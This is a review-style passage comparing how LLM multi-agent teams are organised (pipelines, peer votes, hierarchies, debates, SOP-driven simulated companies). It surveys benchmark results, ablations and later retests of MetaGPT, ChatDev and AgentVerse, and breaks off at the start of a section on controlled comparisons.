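# Empirical comparisons of organisational topologies in LLM multi-agent frameworks

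## What is being compared: chains, peer groups, hierarchies, debates and written procedures

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. With additional code, it can also run software, search the web and exchange messages with other models. Since 2023 researchers have joined these models into teams that write programs, answer questions and draft reports, and they call each team member an agent. Most teams imitate human arrangements such as assembly lines, committees, bosses with subordinates, debates before a judge, and small software companies with job titles and paperwork. Several leading AI laboratories now offer coding tools that let a user coordinate multiple model instances on one project, as Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues note in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026).

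An organisational topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom in a multi-agent team, and who may direct others, reject their work or make decisions. Experiments test whether the topology makes a difference when the models and the task stay the same. It could affect the quality of the finished work, whether any agent notices a mistake along the way, what happens when one agent malfunctions, or how easily a person can later work out what the team did. The results are hard to compare, largely because research groups use the same few terms, especially "flat" and "hierarchical", for teams with quite different structures.

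### Agents, frameworks and teams

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts what it does next. In this account, an agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that composes the prompts, calls tools, processes the answers, tracks the state of the work and repeats this loop until the task is complete. The language model is called the agent's backbone model. All agents in a team can share one backbone, so the "tester" and the "programmer" may be the same model with different instructions.

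A framework is software that defines a team of agents and runs it. MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse, all from 2023, have a built-in way of working. Others, such as AutoGen and LangGraph, are closer to construction kits, and some researchers use them to build their own teams for comparing topologies under controlled conditions.

Mieczkowski and colleagues use four properties from the theory of distributed computing to define a team of agents: each agent works from its own local context, agents coordinate by exchanging messages, several work at the same time, and any of them can fail. Simultaneous work fits least well, since the agents in MetaGPT and in several of the test teams take turns. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as single-agent when one model instance controls one loop of perceiving, planning and acting, however much it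 criticises its own drafts. The single-agent baseline is such a system, given the same task as the team and ideally the same tools and computing budget.

### The topology as a graph

Draw each agent as a point and each channel for messages as an arrow from sender to receiver, and the result is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E, a subset of V × V, is the set of arrows. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, use this notation to define three structures:

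- A linear system is a directed path, A → B → C. The first agent only sends, the last only receives, and every agent in between has exactly one incoming and one outgoing arrow.
- A flat system is a complete graph, with arrows in both directions between every pair of agents.
- A hierarchical system is a rooted tree. One agent, the root, has no incoming arrow, every other agent has exactly one, and there are no loops.

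With five agents, the flat graph has twenty arrows and each of the others has four.

The definitions do not sort the cases well. A directed path meets every condition for a rooted tree, so every linear system also counts as hierarchical under the formula. Huang and colleagues' sketch of a hierarchical team, A → (B ↔ C), is not a tree, because B and C form a loop. Their labels for real frameworks therefore depend on an interpretation of how each framework works, and the arrows alone would not yield the same labels.

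A message graph also omits much of what makes an organisation, most plainly authority. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) built two teams with the same roles and, by their account, the same communication links. A manager agent could only comment on a worker's output in one team, while its instruction obliged the worker to revise in the other. The graph doesn't show this difference, which is the one they wanted to study.

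The graph also omits the division of roles, since an arrow between two agents looks the same whether they are a programmer and a tester or two programmers. It doesn't show how the team reaches a final answer, which may be by voting, merging drafts, accepting whatever the last agent produced or leaving the choice to a judge. It can also mislead when agents share memory, because if all of them read and write one common store, each can in effect reach every other, even when they act in strict order. Formal treatments include some of these details. Kim and colleagues separate the communication topology from an "orchestration policy", and *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), separates the graph from the roles, the message protocol and the policies by which agents collaborate.

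The word "graph" can also refer to a plan of the work. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), the points are subtasks, and an arrow means that one subtask must finish before the next can begin. Two teams with very different lines of command could follow the same plan.

### One small task, five arrangements

The AgentVerse system was asked to write a desktop calculator in Python with buttons to click. If the first draft crashed when the user divided by zero, the arrangements would differ in which agent was likely to find the crash and what that agent could do about it.

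*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework modelled on a software company. Its agents follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), which fixes the order of roles and the documents each must hand on. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document with user stories and a pool of requirements. The architect uses this to derive a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts of the program and a diagram of the sequence in which those parts interact. The project manager distributes the tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes test cases. The agents exchange documents and diagrams instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues liken free conversation between models to Chinese whispers, in which a message arrives distorted after a few rounds.

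The documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the types of document relevant to its role and starts only when everything it depends on has arrived, so the engineer can consult the original requirements as well as the architect's version of them. Two steps could expose the crash. The engineer writes and runs unit tests on its own code, debugging until they pass or it has used three retries, and the quality-assurance engineer adds further tests. Hong and colleagues introduced the engineer's loop because their first versions had overlooked errors during review. An omission in an earlier document is harder to repair. If the requirements document omits division by zero, the architect designs without it, and the engineer checks its code against documents with the same gap.

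*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also imitates a software company, but its agents talk in pairs. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, then splits coding into writing and completing the code, and testing into a code review and a system test that runs the program. In each subtask, an instructor agent gives instructions and an assistant agent responds with a solution. They go back and forth until they agree or reach a limit on the number of exchanges. When an instruction is vague, the assistant may first reverse the roles and ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues designed this role reversal to reduce invented or incomplete code.

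In this scheme the calculator's crash would most likely surface in the testing phase, and a programmer would fix it in conversation with the reviewer or tester. Only the agreed solution passes from one phase to the next, which limits how much each agent has to read. However, if the design pair had considered an error message for division by zero and dropped it, the testers would not learn why. ChatDev is a chain overall, but within each phase one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out.

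*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) sets the agents' roles for each task. A recruiter agent reads the request and describes the experts it needs, which in the calculator run included a user-interface designer and a software tester. The experts then reach a solution through either a horizontal or a vertical structure. In the horizontal structure, each expert offers and refines a proposal, and the framework merges the proposals, for example by summarising them. In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver, drafts the program and revises it in response to the others' reviews until the reviewers agree or it reaches the round limit. Chen and colleagues prefer the vertical structure for software, which calls for one refined answer.

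After the discussion, agents carry out the decision, and an evaluator, which can be another agent or a person, compares the result with the goal. If the evaluator finds the crash, it sends written feedback to the recruiter, which can change the group's members before the next round. MetaGPT and ChatDev cannot change their groups this way because they fix the roles before the work begins.

A peer group with a vote has no manager. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), for instance, flat teams have three, five or seven members, odd numbers to avoid ties. Each agent submits a judgement in the last round, and the majority decides. Voting suits questions with short answers. Five calculator programs will hardly ever match line for line, so each peer would have to write a version, read the others and vote for the one to deliver. The crash then reaches the user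 only if most of the group prefers a version that contains it. However, no agent has to run the code unless the experimenter assigns that task. All five drafts might well share a mistake if they come from one backbone model, and that mistake would go unchallenged.

In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. The Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) framework has two debaters and one judge. If the task were to write a calculator, each debater would propose a version and criticise the other's, and one might point out that the other's program fails on division by zero. The judge sees both versions and decides the result but writes no code, so the outcome depends on whether at least one version is sound and whether the judge can recognise it.

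### The labels overlap

None of the usual names refers to a single feature. MetaGPT has specialised roles, follows a standard operating procedure (SOP) and passes work along a line, so "role-based", "SOP-driven" and "linear" all describe it correctly. Huang and colleagues, who put a faulty agent into six existing systems, class it as linear. Mieczkowski and colleagues treat it as a pipeline in their study of task graphs. Qi and colleagues class it and ChatDev as hybrid systems, because a central procedure constrains agents that otherwise carry out their roles in a decentralised way.

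A debate with a judge is also hard to classify. Huang and colleagues call it hierarchical, although the two debaters are equals. They also class AgentVerse as hierarchical, though its horizontal structure would fit better under "flat". One of their two flat systems, Camel, has a "User" agent that refines the output of an "Assistant" agent, much like ChatDev's pairs of instructor and assistant. The other, SPP, is a single model that plays two to five characters, and it would probably count as one agent under Kim and colleagues' definition.

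"Flat" has its loosest meaning in two test systems from 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, use it for a chain with one extra branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. Agachan and colleagues use it for a fixed sequence of workers around a shared board, with a manager who may comment but not reject. Neither system includes peer discussion or voting. Both are closer to what Huang and colleagues call linear than to what they call flat.

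The meaning of "hierarchical" also varies. The agent at the top may assign work, send work back or decide the final answer, and only some of the teams described below give it all three powers.

| Study | Label in the study | Arrangement that the researchers built or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | MetaGPT with five agents; Self-collaboration with an analyser, a coder and a tester |
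| | Flat | Camel, two agents, one refining the other's output; SPP, one model in two to five personas |
| | Hierarchical | MAD, two debaters and a judge who gives the final result; AgentVerse with four agents, including a solver and a critic |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sequential | Planner → worker → verifier → decision agent |
| | Flat | The same chain, plus a direct branch from worker to decision agent |
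| | Hierarchical | A supervisor delegates to a worker, receives the evidence, verifies it and decides |
| Agachan and colleagues | Flat | Researcher, analyst, writer and critic in fixed order around a shared board; the manager may only comment |
| | Hierarchical | The same roles and board; the manager may reject work and oblige a revision, at most twice in a run |
| *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* | Flat | Three, five or seven agents; majority vote |
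| | Hierarchical | A leader with three subordinates, or a leader, two managers and four subordinates; the leader instructs, decides and may override the majority |
| Kim and colleagues | Independent | Agents work in isolation; the system combines their outputs |
| | Decentralised | Agents exchange messages directly with each other |
| | Centralised | Messages pass through a coordinating agent |
| | Hybrid | A coordinating agent, plus direct messages between the others |
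| Mieczkowski and colleagues, on task graphs | Pipeline | MetaGPT with its five roles |
| | Leader-worker | A lead synthesises and assigns tasks to four workers |
| | Decentralised | Five peers |
| | Static graph | A lead fixes the assignments in advance and nobody can change them |
| | LATTE (the proposed system) | A lead approves changes to a shared task graph; workers propose subtasks and may claim open ones |
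| Mieczkowski and colleagues, on distributed systems | Pre-assigned | Up to five agents, each with subtasks fixed in advance |
| | Decentralised | Up to five agents who choose their own subtasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Horizontal | Every expert proposes; the framework merges the proposals |
| | Vertical | One solver drafts, the other experts review |

### The four outcomes

Quality without faults is how good the team's product is when nobody has tampered with anything. For short programming tasks, a common measure is Pass@1, the share of problems for which a single attempt passes all the tests. Measures for whole applications are less exact. Hong and colleagues had people grade whether the software ran on a scale from 1 to 4, while Qian and colleagues combined several automatic measures, including how similar the request and the code are in meaning. A program can closely match its description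 and still crash, so a high score on one of these measures does not guarantee a high score on another.

Error detection is whether an agent, or the software that runs the team, notices a mistake before the run ends. It is separate from repair, since a reviewer may flag a crash that the programmer then fails to fix. The opposite of detection is a silent failure, in which a run ends wrongly with no immediate sign of an error. Zhou and colleagues count a run as silent when a damaged message travels on without rejection or termination and the task fails. They also record whether a team showed any handling response, but warn that this does not prove full detection, correction and recovery.

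The third outcome, resilience, is how little performance falls when one agent is faulty or a message goes astray. Researchers usually measure it by fault injection: they introduce errors deliberately, at a chosen point, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. There is more than one way to express the damage. Huang and colleagues report the fall in the average score. Zhou and colleagues use what they call clean-conditional loss, which looks only at tasks that the team solves when left alone:

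L = (faulted runs that fail although the matching clean run succeeded) ÷ (all faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded)

Suppose a team solves 60 of 100 tasks without a fault and 45 of those same 60 with one. Its score falls by 15 points, and its L is 15/60, or 25 per cent. A weaker team that goes from 30 solved tasks to 15 of the same 30 also loses 15 points, but its L is 50 per cent. The two measures can therefore rank teams differently, and a team that solves few tasks even without a fault can look resilient when the loss is measured in points, because it has few solved tasks to lose.

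Ease of inspection matters to people outside the team who may have to answer for its results. They may need to use a run's trace, the record of its messages and actions, to find which agent went wrong and at which step, a task known as failure attribution. Designers often claim that their systems are easier to inspect. Qian and colleagues argue that a chain lets people examine the intermediate solutions, and Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that an explicit task graph makes a team easier to audit. These arguments from design are reasonable, but measuring ease of inspection requires giving people traces and recording how often, and how fast, they find the fault.

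### Why comparing whole frameworks mixes causes

Running MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse on the same tasks would not isolate the effect of topology, because the frameworks differ in too many other ways. MetaGPT's product manager can search the web, and its engineer runs tests on its own code. ChatDev's agents converse, while MetaGPT's write documents. AgentVerse can change its membership between rounds. If one of them produced a better calculator, the improvement might come entirely from the extra test run rather than from the order in which agents exchanged messages. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for comparing architectures with different prompts, tools or computing budgets, and Agachan and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams.

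Frameworks sorted into classes still differ in more than their topology. The six systems that Huang and colleagues tested have between two and five agents. In MAD, two debaters work on the same question, whereas MetaGPT has one engineer to write the code, so an advantage for the debate could come from the second attempt as much as from the judge. The researchers also had to rewrite some prompts to fit their tasks, and they ran every system with direct messages and no broadcasting. MetaGPT as published relies on a pool that all agents can read, so the tested version may have lacked one of the features that distinguish it from a plain chain.

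Comparisons inside one framework isolate the effect of topology better. Chen and colleagues ran AgentVerse with either a group or a single agent in the discussion stage and kept the recruiting, acting and evaluating stages in both, which separates the effect of discussion from that of the other stages. Purpose-built test systems hold more constant. Agachan and colleagues gave both of their teams the same worker prompts, tools and data, and for each product the same assignment of models to roles. The teams still differ in more than the manager's authority. The manager with the power to reject reads the whole shared board, while the manager without it reads only the latest output, and the maximum run length is fifteen steps for one team and nine for the other. In the test system of Zhou and colleagues, a single supervisor replaces three separate agents, so the number of agents changes along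 with the topology.

Token use is the hardest variable to control. A team that revises its work uses more tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's use) than one that does not, and it might do better for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues therefore give every configuration the same computing budget. But this leaves each member of a larger team with a smaller share, which they name as a reason why teams struggle on tasks that need many tools. With equal budgets, the experiment tests how well a topology uses a given amount of computing. If each team may instead use as many tokens as its procedure requires, the experiment tests the combined effect of the procedure and its token use, and it could rank the topologies differently.

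## Developers' own tests of the frameworks, and later retests

In 2023 the developers of MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgentVerse each published tests that favoured their own framework. MetaGPT outperformed ChatDev in the MetaGPT paper but did worse in the ChatDev paper, and AgentVerse's groups of agents outperformed single agents on most tasks. Whole frameworks differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of topology, but the developers also tested versions with a part removed, which provide some evidence about it. Other researchers later retested AgentVerse and MetaGPT with newer models, and both did considerably worse than the original papers suggested.

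### Short programming problems

HumanEval is a collection of 164 programming problems. The model reads the description of a function and writes the code, and automated tests decide whether the code is right. MBPP is a similar collection, with 427 problems in the version that Hong and colleagues used. They scored MetaGPT by Pass@1, the case k = 1 of a general formula. If a system makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

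Pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c ÷ n, the share of attempts that pass.

MetaGPT, running on GPT-4, scored 85.9 per cent on HumanEval and 87.7 per cent on MBPP. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's published HumanEval score of 67 per cent for GPT-4 alone, which makes MetaGPT look 19 points better than the model it runs on.

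Most of that gap comes from the choice of baseline. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues report running GPT-4 on HumanEval five times in each of three set-ups. The model averaged 72.4 per cent when prompted with only the problem, 81.2 per cent when a simple text-matching rule extracted the code from its reply, and 80.0 per cent when told to reply only in Python. The lower scores are therefore largely due to how the model formatted its answers.

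Having MetaGPT's engineer agent run its code and correct the errors added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP. Without this step, MetaGPT would score 81.7 per cent on HumanEval, a lead of less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems over a single GPT-4 call whose code is properly extracted. Assuming the GPT-4 versions were comparable, nearly all of MetaGPT's remaining advantage came from running the code, which a single agent with a Python interpreter can also do. This is not very surprising, since each problem asks for only one function and so leaves little work for the product manager and architect agents.

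Chen and colleagues used a better set of baselines for AgentVerse. They compared one model with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks it to reason step by step, against AgentVerse with one agent in its discussion stage ("Solo") and with several ("Group"). On HumanEval with GPT-4, the three settings scored 83.5, 87.2 and 89.0 per cent. Comparing Solo with Group isolates the effect of discussion: Group solved three more problems with GPT-4 and two more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

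Differences of that size could easily be chance. In Hong and colleagues' appendix, the five GPT-4 runs with code extraction differed by as many as seven problems, even with an identical set-up. The six-problem difference between the chain-of-thought prompt and Solo was larger than the differences in question, but Solo introduced several changes at once. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues had added an agent that wrote unit tests, and the framework passed the test results to the evaluator.

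The two papers also report different scores for a single agent. Both used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which averaged 35.7 per cent on HumanEval with Hong and colleagues' bare prompt, 57.7 per cent with their Python-only instruction, and 73.8 per cent with Chen and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt. Changing the prompt alone moved the single agent's score by 38 points, more than any team structure did in either paper.

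### Whole applications, and two opposite rankings

Team structure can matter more when the task is to write a complete program. Hong and colleagues assembled SoftwareDev, a set of 70 such tasks, and compared frameworks on seven of them: five small games, an Excel file processor and a customer record manager. MetaGPT averaged 3.9 on their four-point scale, and ChatDev averaged 2.1. AgentVerse received the lowest grade, meaning complete failure, on all seven, although Chen and colleagues had shown it building a working calculator.

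The comparison with ChatDev used only seven tasks and may have overstated MetaGPT's performance. Without the step that runs the code, MetaGPT averaged 3.67 on those seven tasks but 3.36 over all 70.

Qian and colleagues built a larger test set, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). It has 1,200 short software requests in 40 categories, which a language model drafted from existing software descriptions and people helped to refine. They ran ChatDev, MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, a single-agent program writer, all on ChatGPT-3.5, and scored the results on three measures:

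- Completeness is the share of programs that contain no placeholder code, such as an empty function marked "to do".
- Executability is the share that compile and run directly.
- Consistency is the similarity in meaning between the request and the code, which they compute by turning each into a list of numbers (an embedding) and taking the cosine of the angle between the two.

Their overall "quality" score is the product of the three.

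| Test set and measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| SoftwareDev: mean grade from 1 to 4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| SoftwareDev: manual corrections needed | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| SoftwareDev: lines of code | 78 | 251 |
| SoftwareDev: tokens | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| SRDD: completeness | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SRDD: executability | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| SRDD: consistency | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| SRDD: quality | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| SRDD: lines of code | 144 | 153 |
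| SRDD: tokens | 22,949 | 29,279 |

The two papers' results differ more for MetaGPT than for ChatDev. A grade of 2 or more on Hong and colleagues' scale means the program runs, which is close to what Qian and colleagues call executable. By that standard, ChatDev produced running programs for five of the seven SoftwareDev tasks (71 per cent) and 88 per cent of the SRDD requests. MetaGPT did so for all seven SoftwareDev tasks and 41 per cent of the SRDD requests.

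The backbone model probably explains part of the drop. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on five tasks, MetaGPT's mean grade fell from 3.8 to 2.8, and with the open model DeepSeek Coder 33B it fell to 1.4. MetaGPT depends on each agent writing a correct formal document for the next, and a weaker model may be worse at this than at conversation. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

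The measures also assess different things. A Snake game that only opens a window counts as executable, but a grader who expected a playable game would give it a 2. A good game with one leftover placeholder counts as incomplete, though a grader might never notice the placeholder. The quality score depends heavily on executability. ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, and its executability score is 2.1 times MetaGPT's. Consistency contributes little because it ranges only from 0.76 to 0.80 across the three systems. The published quality scores are products of averages, which do not show whether the complete programs were also the ones that ran, so the scores do not give the share of programs that are good in all three respects.

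Human preferences also conflict. In Qian and colleagues' paired comparisons, people preferred ChatDev's program 88 per cent of the time and MetaGPT's 8 per cent. GPT-4, judging the same pairing, preferred ChatDev's 57 per cent of the time and MetaGPT's 38 per cent. The people who graded the SoftwareDev programs favoured MetaGPT. The two tests must have differed in more than their judges, because ChatDev's programs were almost twice as long in its own developers' test as in Hong and colleagues'.

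Both papers do report that MetaGPT uses more tokens than ChatDev. GPT-Engineer, a single agent, used far fewer than either, about 7,200 per program. On ChatGPT-3.5, MetaGPT's simulated company of five roles used four times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and scored almost the same for quality, 0.15 against 0.14. MetaGPT scored slightly lower than GPT-Engineer on completeness and consistency and higher on executability.

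Neither ranking is evidence for or against chains, since ChatDev and MetaGPT are both chains overall.

### Discussion that helps and discussion that misleads

Comparing Solo with Group gives better evidence about structure. Chen and colleagues ran their three settings on four more kinds of task. The task in FED is to write the next reply in a conversation, which GPT-4 compares with a human reply. In CommonGen-Challenge, it is to write a paragraph that uses 20 given concepts. MGSM consists of primary-school mathematics problems, and the logic grid puzzles require several steps of deduction. All scores are percentages.

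| Task | GPT-3.5: one prompt | GPT-3.5: Solo | GPT-3.5: Group | GPT-4: one prompt | GPT-4: Solo | GPT-4: Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (FED) | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing (CommonGen-Challenge) | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic grid puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |

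The largest gain in the table, 17 points on the writing task with GPT-3.5, came without a second agent in the discussion. AgentVerse checked each draft for missing concepts and sent the list to the evaluator. The score on this task is the share of concepts that the paragraph covers, so the framework in effect showed the agent which concepts to add to raise its score.

Discussion made GPT-3.5 worse on two of the three tasks it attempted. Chen and colleagues attribute roughly 10 per cent of the errors on MGSM, the mathematics task, to agents that began with the right answer but changed it after mistaken criticism from another agent. The group got 19.2 per cent of the problems wrong, so a tenth of those is about 1.9 points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points by which Group trailed Solo, so mistaken criticism could account for the whole deficit.

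Chen and colleagues saw no such cases with GPT-4. Its group still scored 0.8 points below Solo in mathematics and the same as the simple prompt, so the absence of misleading advice was not enough to make discussion useful. The researchers suggest that the models cope better with bad advice about code because they were trained on so much code, which would explain why GPT-3.5's group gained slightly on HumanEval. That gain was only two problems, which is weak support for the conjecture.

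All these tasks used the vertical structure, with one solver and one or more reviewers. Chen and colleagues recruited four agents for conversation, writing and code but only two for mathematics, because they had noticed that additional reviewers produced more mistaken criticism and more wrong solutions. This is evidence that, with a weak model, reviewers in a hierarchy can introduce more errors than they correct. Because they chose the team size for mathematics after seeing larger teams do badly, the reported score is for a favourable size.

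Chen and colleagues used the horizontal structure, in which peers speak in a fixed order and another agent summarises who will do what, only for tasks with tools such as a web browser and a code interpreter. AgentVerse completed nine of ten such tasks, and a single agent completed three. However, the single agent ran outside the AgentVerse framework, without its evaluator. In six of its seven failures, it stopped before it had met all the requirements, the kind of lapse an evaluator catches. In one AgentVerse run, an agent forgot to look for games similar to the one the user had asked about, and the evaluator's feedback corrected this in the next round. Chen and colleagues did not report a Solo run with the same tools, which would have shown whether the peers were necessary.

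They also did not run the two structures on the same task. Their advice to use reviewers for mathematics and software, and peers for consulting and tools, is a sensible design argument, but their scores do not test it.

### What happens when a role or a phase is missing

Hong and colleagues tested the value of MetaGPT's roles on two software tasks. With only the engineer, both programs failed outright, for a mean grade of 1.0. Adding the product manager raised the mean to 2.0. Adding the architect as a third role raised it to 2.5, but adding the project manager instead left it at 2.0. With all four roles, the mean was 4.0, the top grade. The cost rose from $0.92 with the engineer alone to $1.39 with all four.

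On these figures the roles depend on each other, since adding the architect raised the mean grade by half a point without the project manager and by two points with it. But each mean comes from two programs, so a different grade for one program would shift it by half a point or more. The lone engineer's score is also suspiciously low. GPT-Engineer, a single agent on a weaker model, produced running programs for 36 per cent of the requests in Qian and colleagues' test. MetaGPT's engineer normally works from a requirements document and a design, and it may have failed partly because it had neither.

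Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev's chain after successive phases. Quality was 0.25 after the first draft of the code, rose to 0.37 once the agents had filled in missing code, stayed there after the review and reached 0.40 after testing. Among the components of quality, executability rose from 0.74 before the review to 0.88 after testing, while completeness fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Reviewers complained most often about methods that the programmer had not implemented, but more programs contained placeholders after the review than before it. Perhaps the programmer's repairs introduced new ones.

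The testing phase relied heavily on the Python interpreter. The most common error in that phase was a missing module, at 46 per cent, which the interpreter reports automatically when someone runs the program. The chain ensured that someone ran it and passed the error message to an agent that could act on it.

In their most informative ablation, Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from every agent's instructions but kept the agents, their order and their conversations. Quality fell from 0.40 to 0.22, below that of the version that kept the roles but stopped after the first draft. The programmer wrote command-line programs when it was no longer told to prefer graphical interfaces, and the reviewer made only general remarks when it was no longer told to look carefully for bugs. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, cites this result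 in the discussion of agent profiles, not the one on communication structure, which seems right to me because the message graph did not change.

Removing a role can show that a particular team does worse without it, but not which property of the role mattered. Removing MetaGPT's architect takes away an agent and its connections to other agents, but also a design document, a set of instructions and some model calls. One agent that wrote the requirements, the design and the code in turn might do as well as three agents. Stopping a chain early has the same problem, because a shorter chain also does less work.

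None of the three papers isolates the effect of topology, which would require keeping the roles, documents and number of calls fixed and changing only the connections. In MetaGPT, for instance, the engineer could be given the architect's design but not the original requirements, or the quality-assurance engineer could be allowed to send a design back to the architect.

### Retests with newer models

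Tillmann notes the lack of direct comparisons. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) directly compared five methods that they class as debate, including AgentVerse. They used nine standard benchmarks: five of general knowledge, two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming (HumanEval and MBPP). The underlying models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They ran the original developers' code and adjusted the number of rounds so that each method made about six model calls per question.

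Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a single agent given the instruction "Let's think step by step". They used four models and nine benchmarks, which gives 36 comparisons per method. They ran everything three times and counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | How the team is organised | Better than one agent | No clear difference | Worse |
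|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Mind | Equal agents; majority vote | 13.9% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Multi-Persona | Two opposed debaters; a judge decides | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | Three roles; majority vote, with confidence ratings | 5.6% | 36.1% | 58.3% |
| ChatEval | Fixed roles; majority vote | 11.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |
| AgentVerse | Roles recruited for each task; a judge decides | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |

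AgentVerse's shares work out to 5 wins, 14 ties and 17 losses. Its one clear success in programming was on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, where it scored 85.6 per cent against the single agent's 78.0. This fits the 2023 result. Zhang and colleagues point out that AgentVerse has an extra stage for programming tasks, in which it executes and evaluates the code. That stage did not put it ahead on MBPP, where it scored 58.9 per cent and the single agent 62.3. On MATH, where there is no program to run, it trailed the single agent by eight points.

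The choice of baseline again explains much of the conflict with earlier papers. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods won 34 of 45 comparisons against a single agent that simply answered the question, so a researcher who used only that baseline would conclude that debate works. The step-by-step instruction raised the single agent's score from 66.7 to 78.0 per cent on HumanEval and from 65 to 81 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The debates compared even less favourably when Zhang and colleagues let the single agent answer several times and take a majority vote, which brought its computing budget closer to that of the debates.

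The retest may understate AgentVerse's performance for two reasons. Six calls are few for a framework that recruits experts, drafts, reviews and evaluates, although Zhang and colleagues report that changing the number of rounds or agents seldom reversed the outcome. The four backbone models were also fairly modest for 2025, and Chen and colleagues had found that groups did better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The retest is strong evidence that these methods do not reliably improve results on benchmark questions, but weaker evidence about how well they would work with the best current models.

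These results give little evidence about which topology is better. The two methods with a judge had loss rates of 78 and 47 per cent, and the three with a vote had 42, 58 and 28 per cent, so the ranges overlap. The methods also differ in their roles and prompts. All five improved when each agent used a backbone chosen at random from several different models, with no change to which agents communicated with each other.

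Mieczkowski and colleagues retested MetaGPT in 2026 as a baseline for LATTE, their system in which agents maintain a shared task graph. They gave it three new tasks: analysing an unfamiliar dataset, debugging an existing library and extending a text-processing library. Every team had five agents and ran each task ten times on each of two backbone models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

MetaGPT's overall accuracy was 34 per cent. The other four teams ranged from 58 per cent, for one that could not change its plan after the start, to 80 per cent, for LATTE. MetaGPT was also the slowest, averaging 11.5 minutes in successful runs, compared with 3.5 to 6.0 minutes for the others.

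| Task | MetaGPT: accuracy | Other four teams: accuracy | MetaGPT: tokens | Other four teams: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 75% | 88–96% | 390,000 | 122,000–403,000 |
| Debugging | 32% | 44–100% | 236,000 | 227,000–792,000 |
| Library extension | 6% | 23–40% | 707,000 | 98,000–194,000 |

MetaGPT's SOP is designed for building new software from a request, so it does not fit these tasks well. A data analysis has to produce findings, and a debugging job starts from code that is already designed. In the library task, all the required functions were known in advance, so the product manager and architect agents had little to decide.

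Poor fit can't be the whole explanation. MetaGPT did best on data analysis, the task furthest from the work it was built for, and worst on the library extension, which mostly involves writing Python modules. That task was hard for all the teams, but MetaGPT used at least three and a half times as many tokens on it as any other team and still came last. Prompts from 2023 may also suit newer models badly.

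This retest has the same weakness as the 2023 papers, because the developers of one of the compared systems chose the tasks. The result is a good reason not to use MetaGPT's simulated software company for debugging, but it is a much weaker argument against chains in general, because Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test a chain whose roles and documents suited debugging.

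## Controlled comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

MetaGPT and ChatDev differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of topology. Four research groups have instead built their own agent teams, run the same models on the same tasks under several topologies, and scored the results mostly against known answers. Their results conflict. In one experiment, small models did better as equals than under a leader, but in another, a simulated company usually did better than the same roles working as peers. In the largest experiment, using a coordinating agent rather than a group of peers changed results by only a few points, and whether a team was worth using at all depended on the task.

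### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same task prompts and tools. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were teams:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs end to end. Nobody compares the outputs or takes a vote.
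- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer together.
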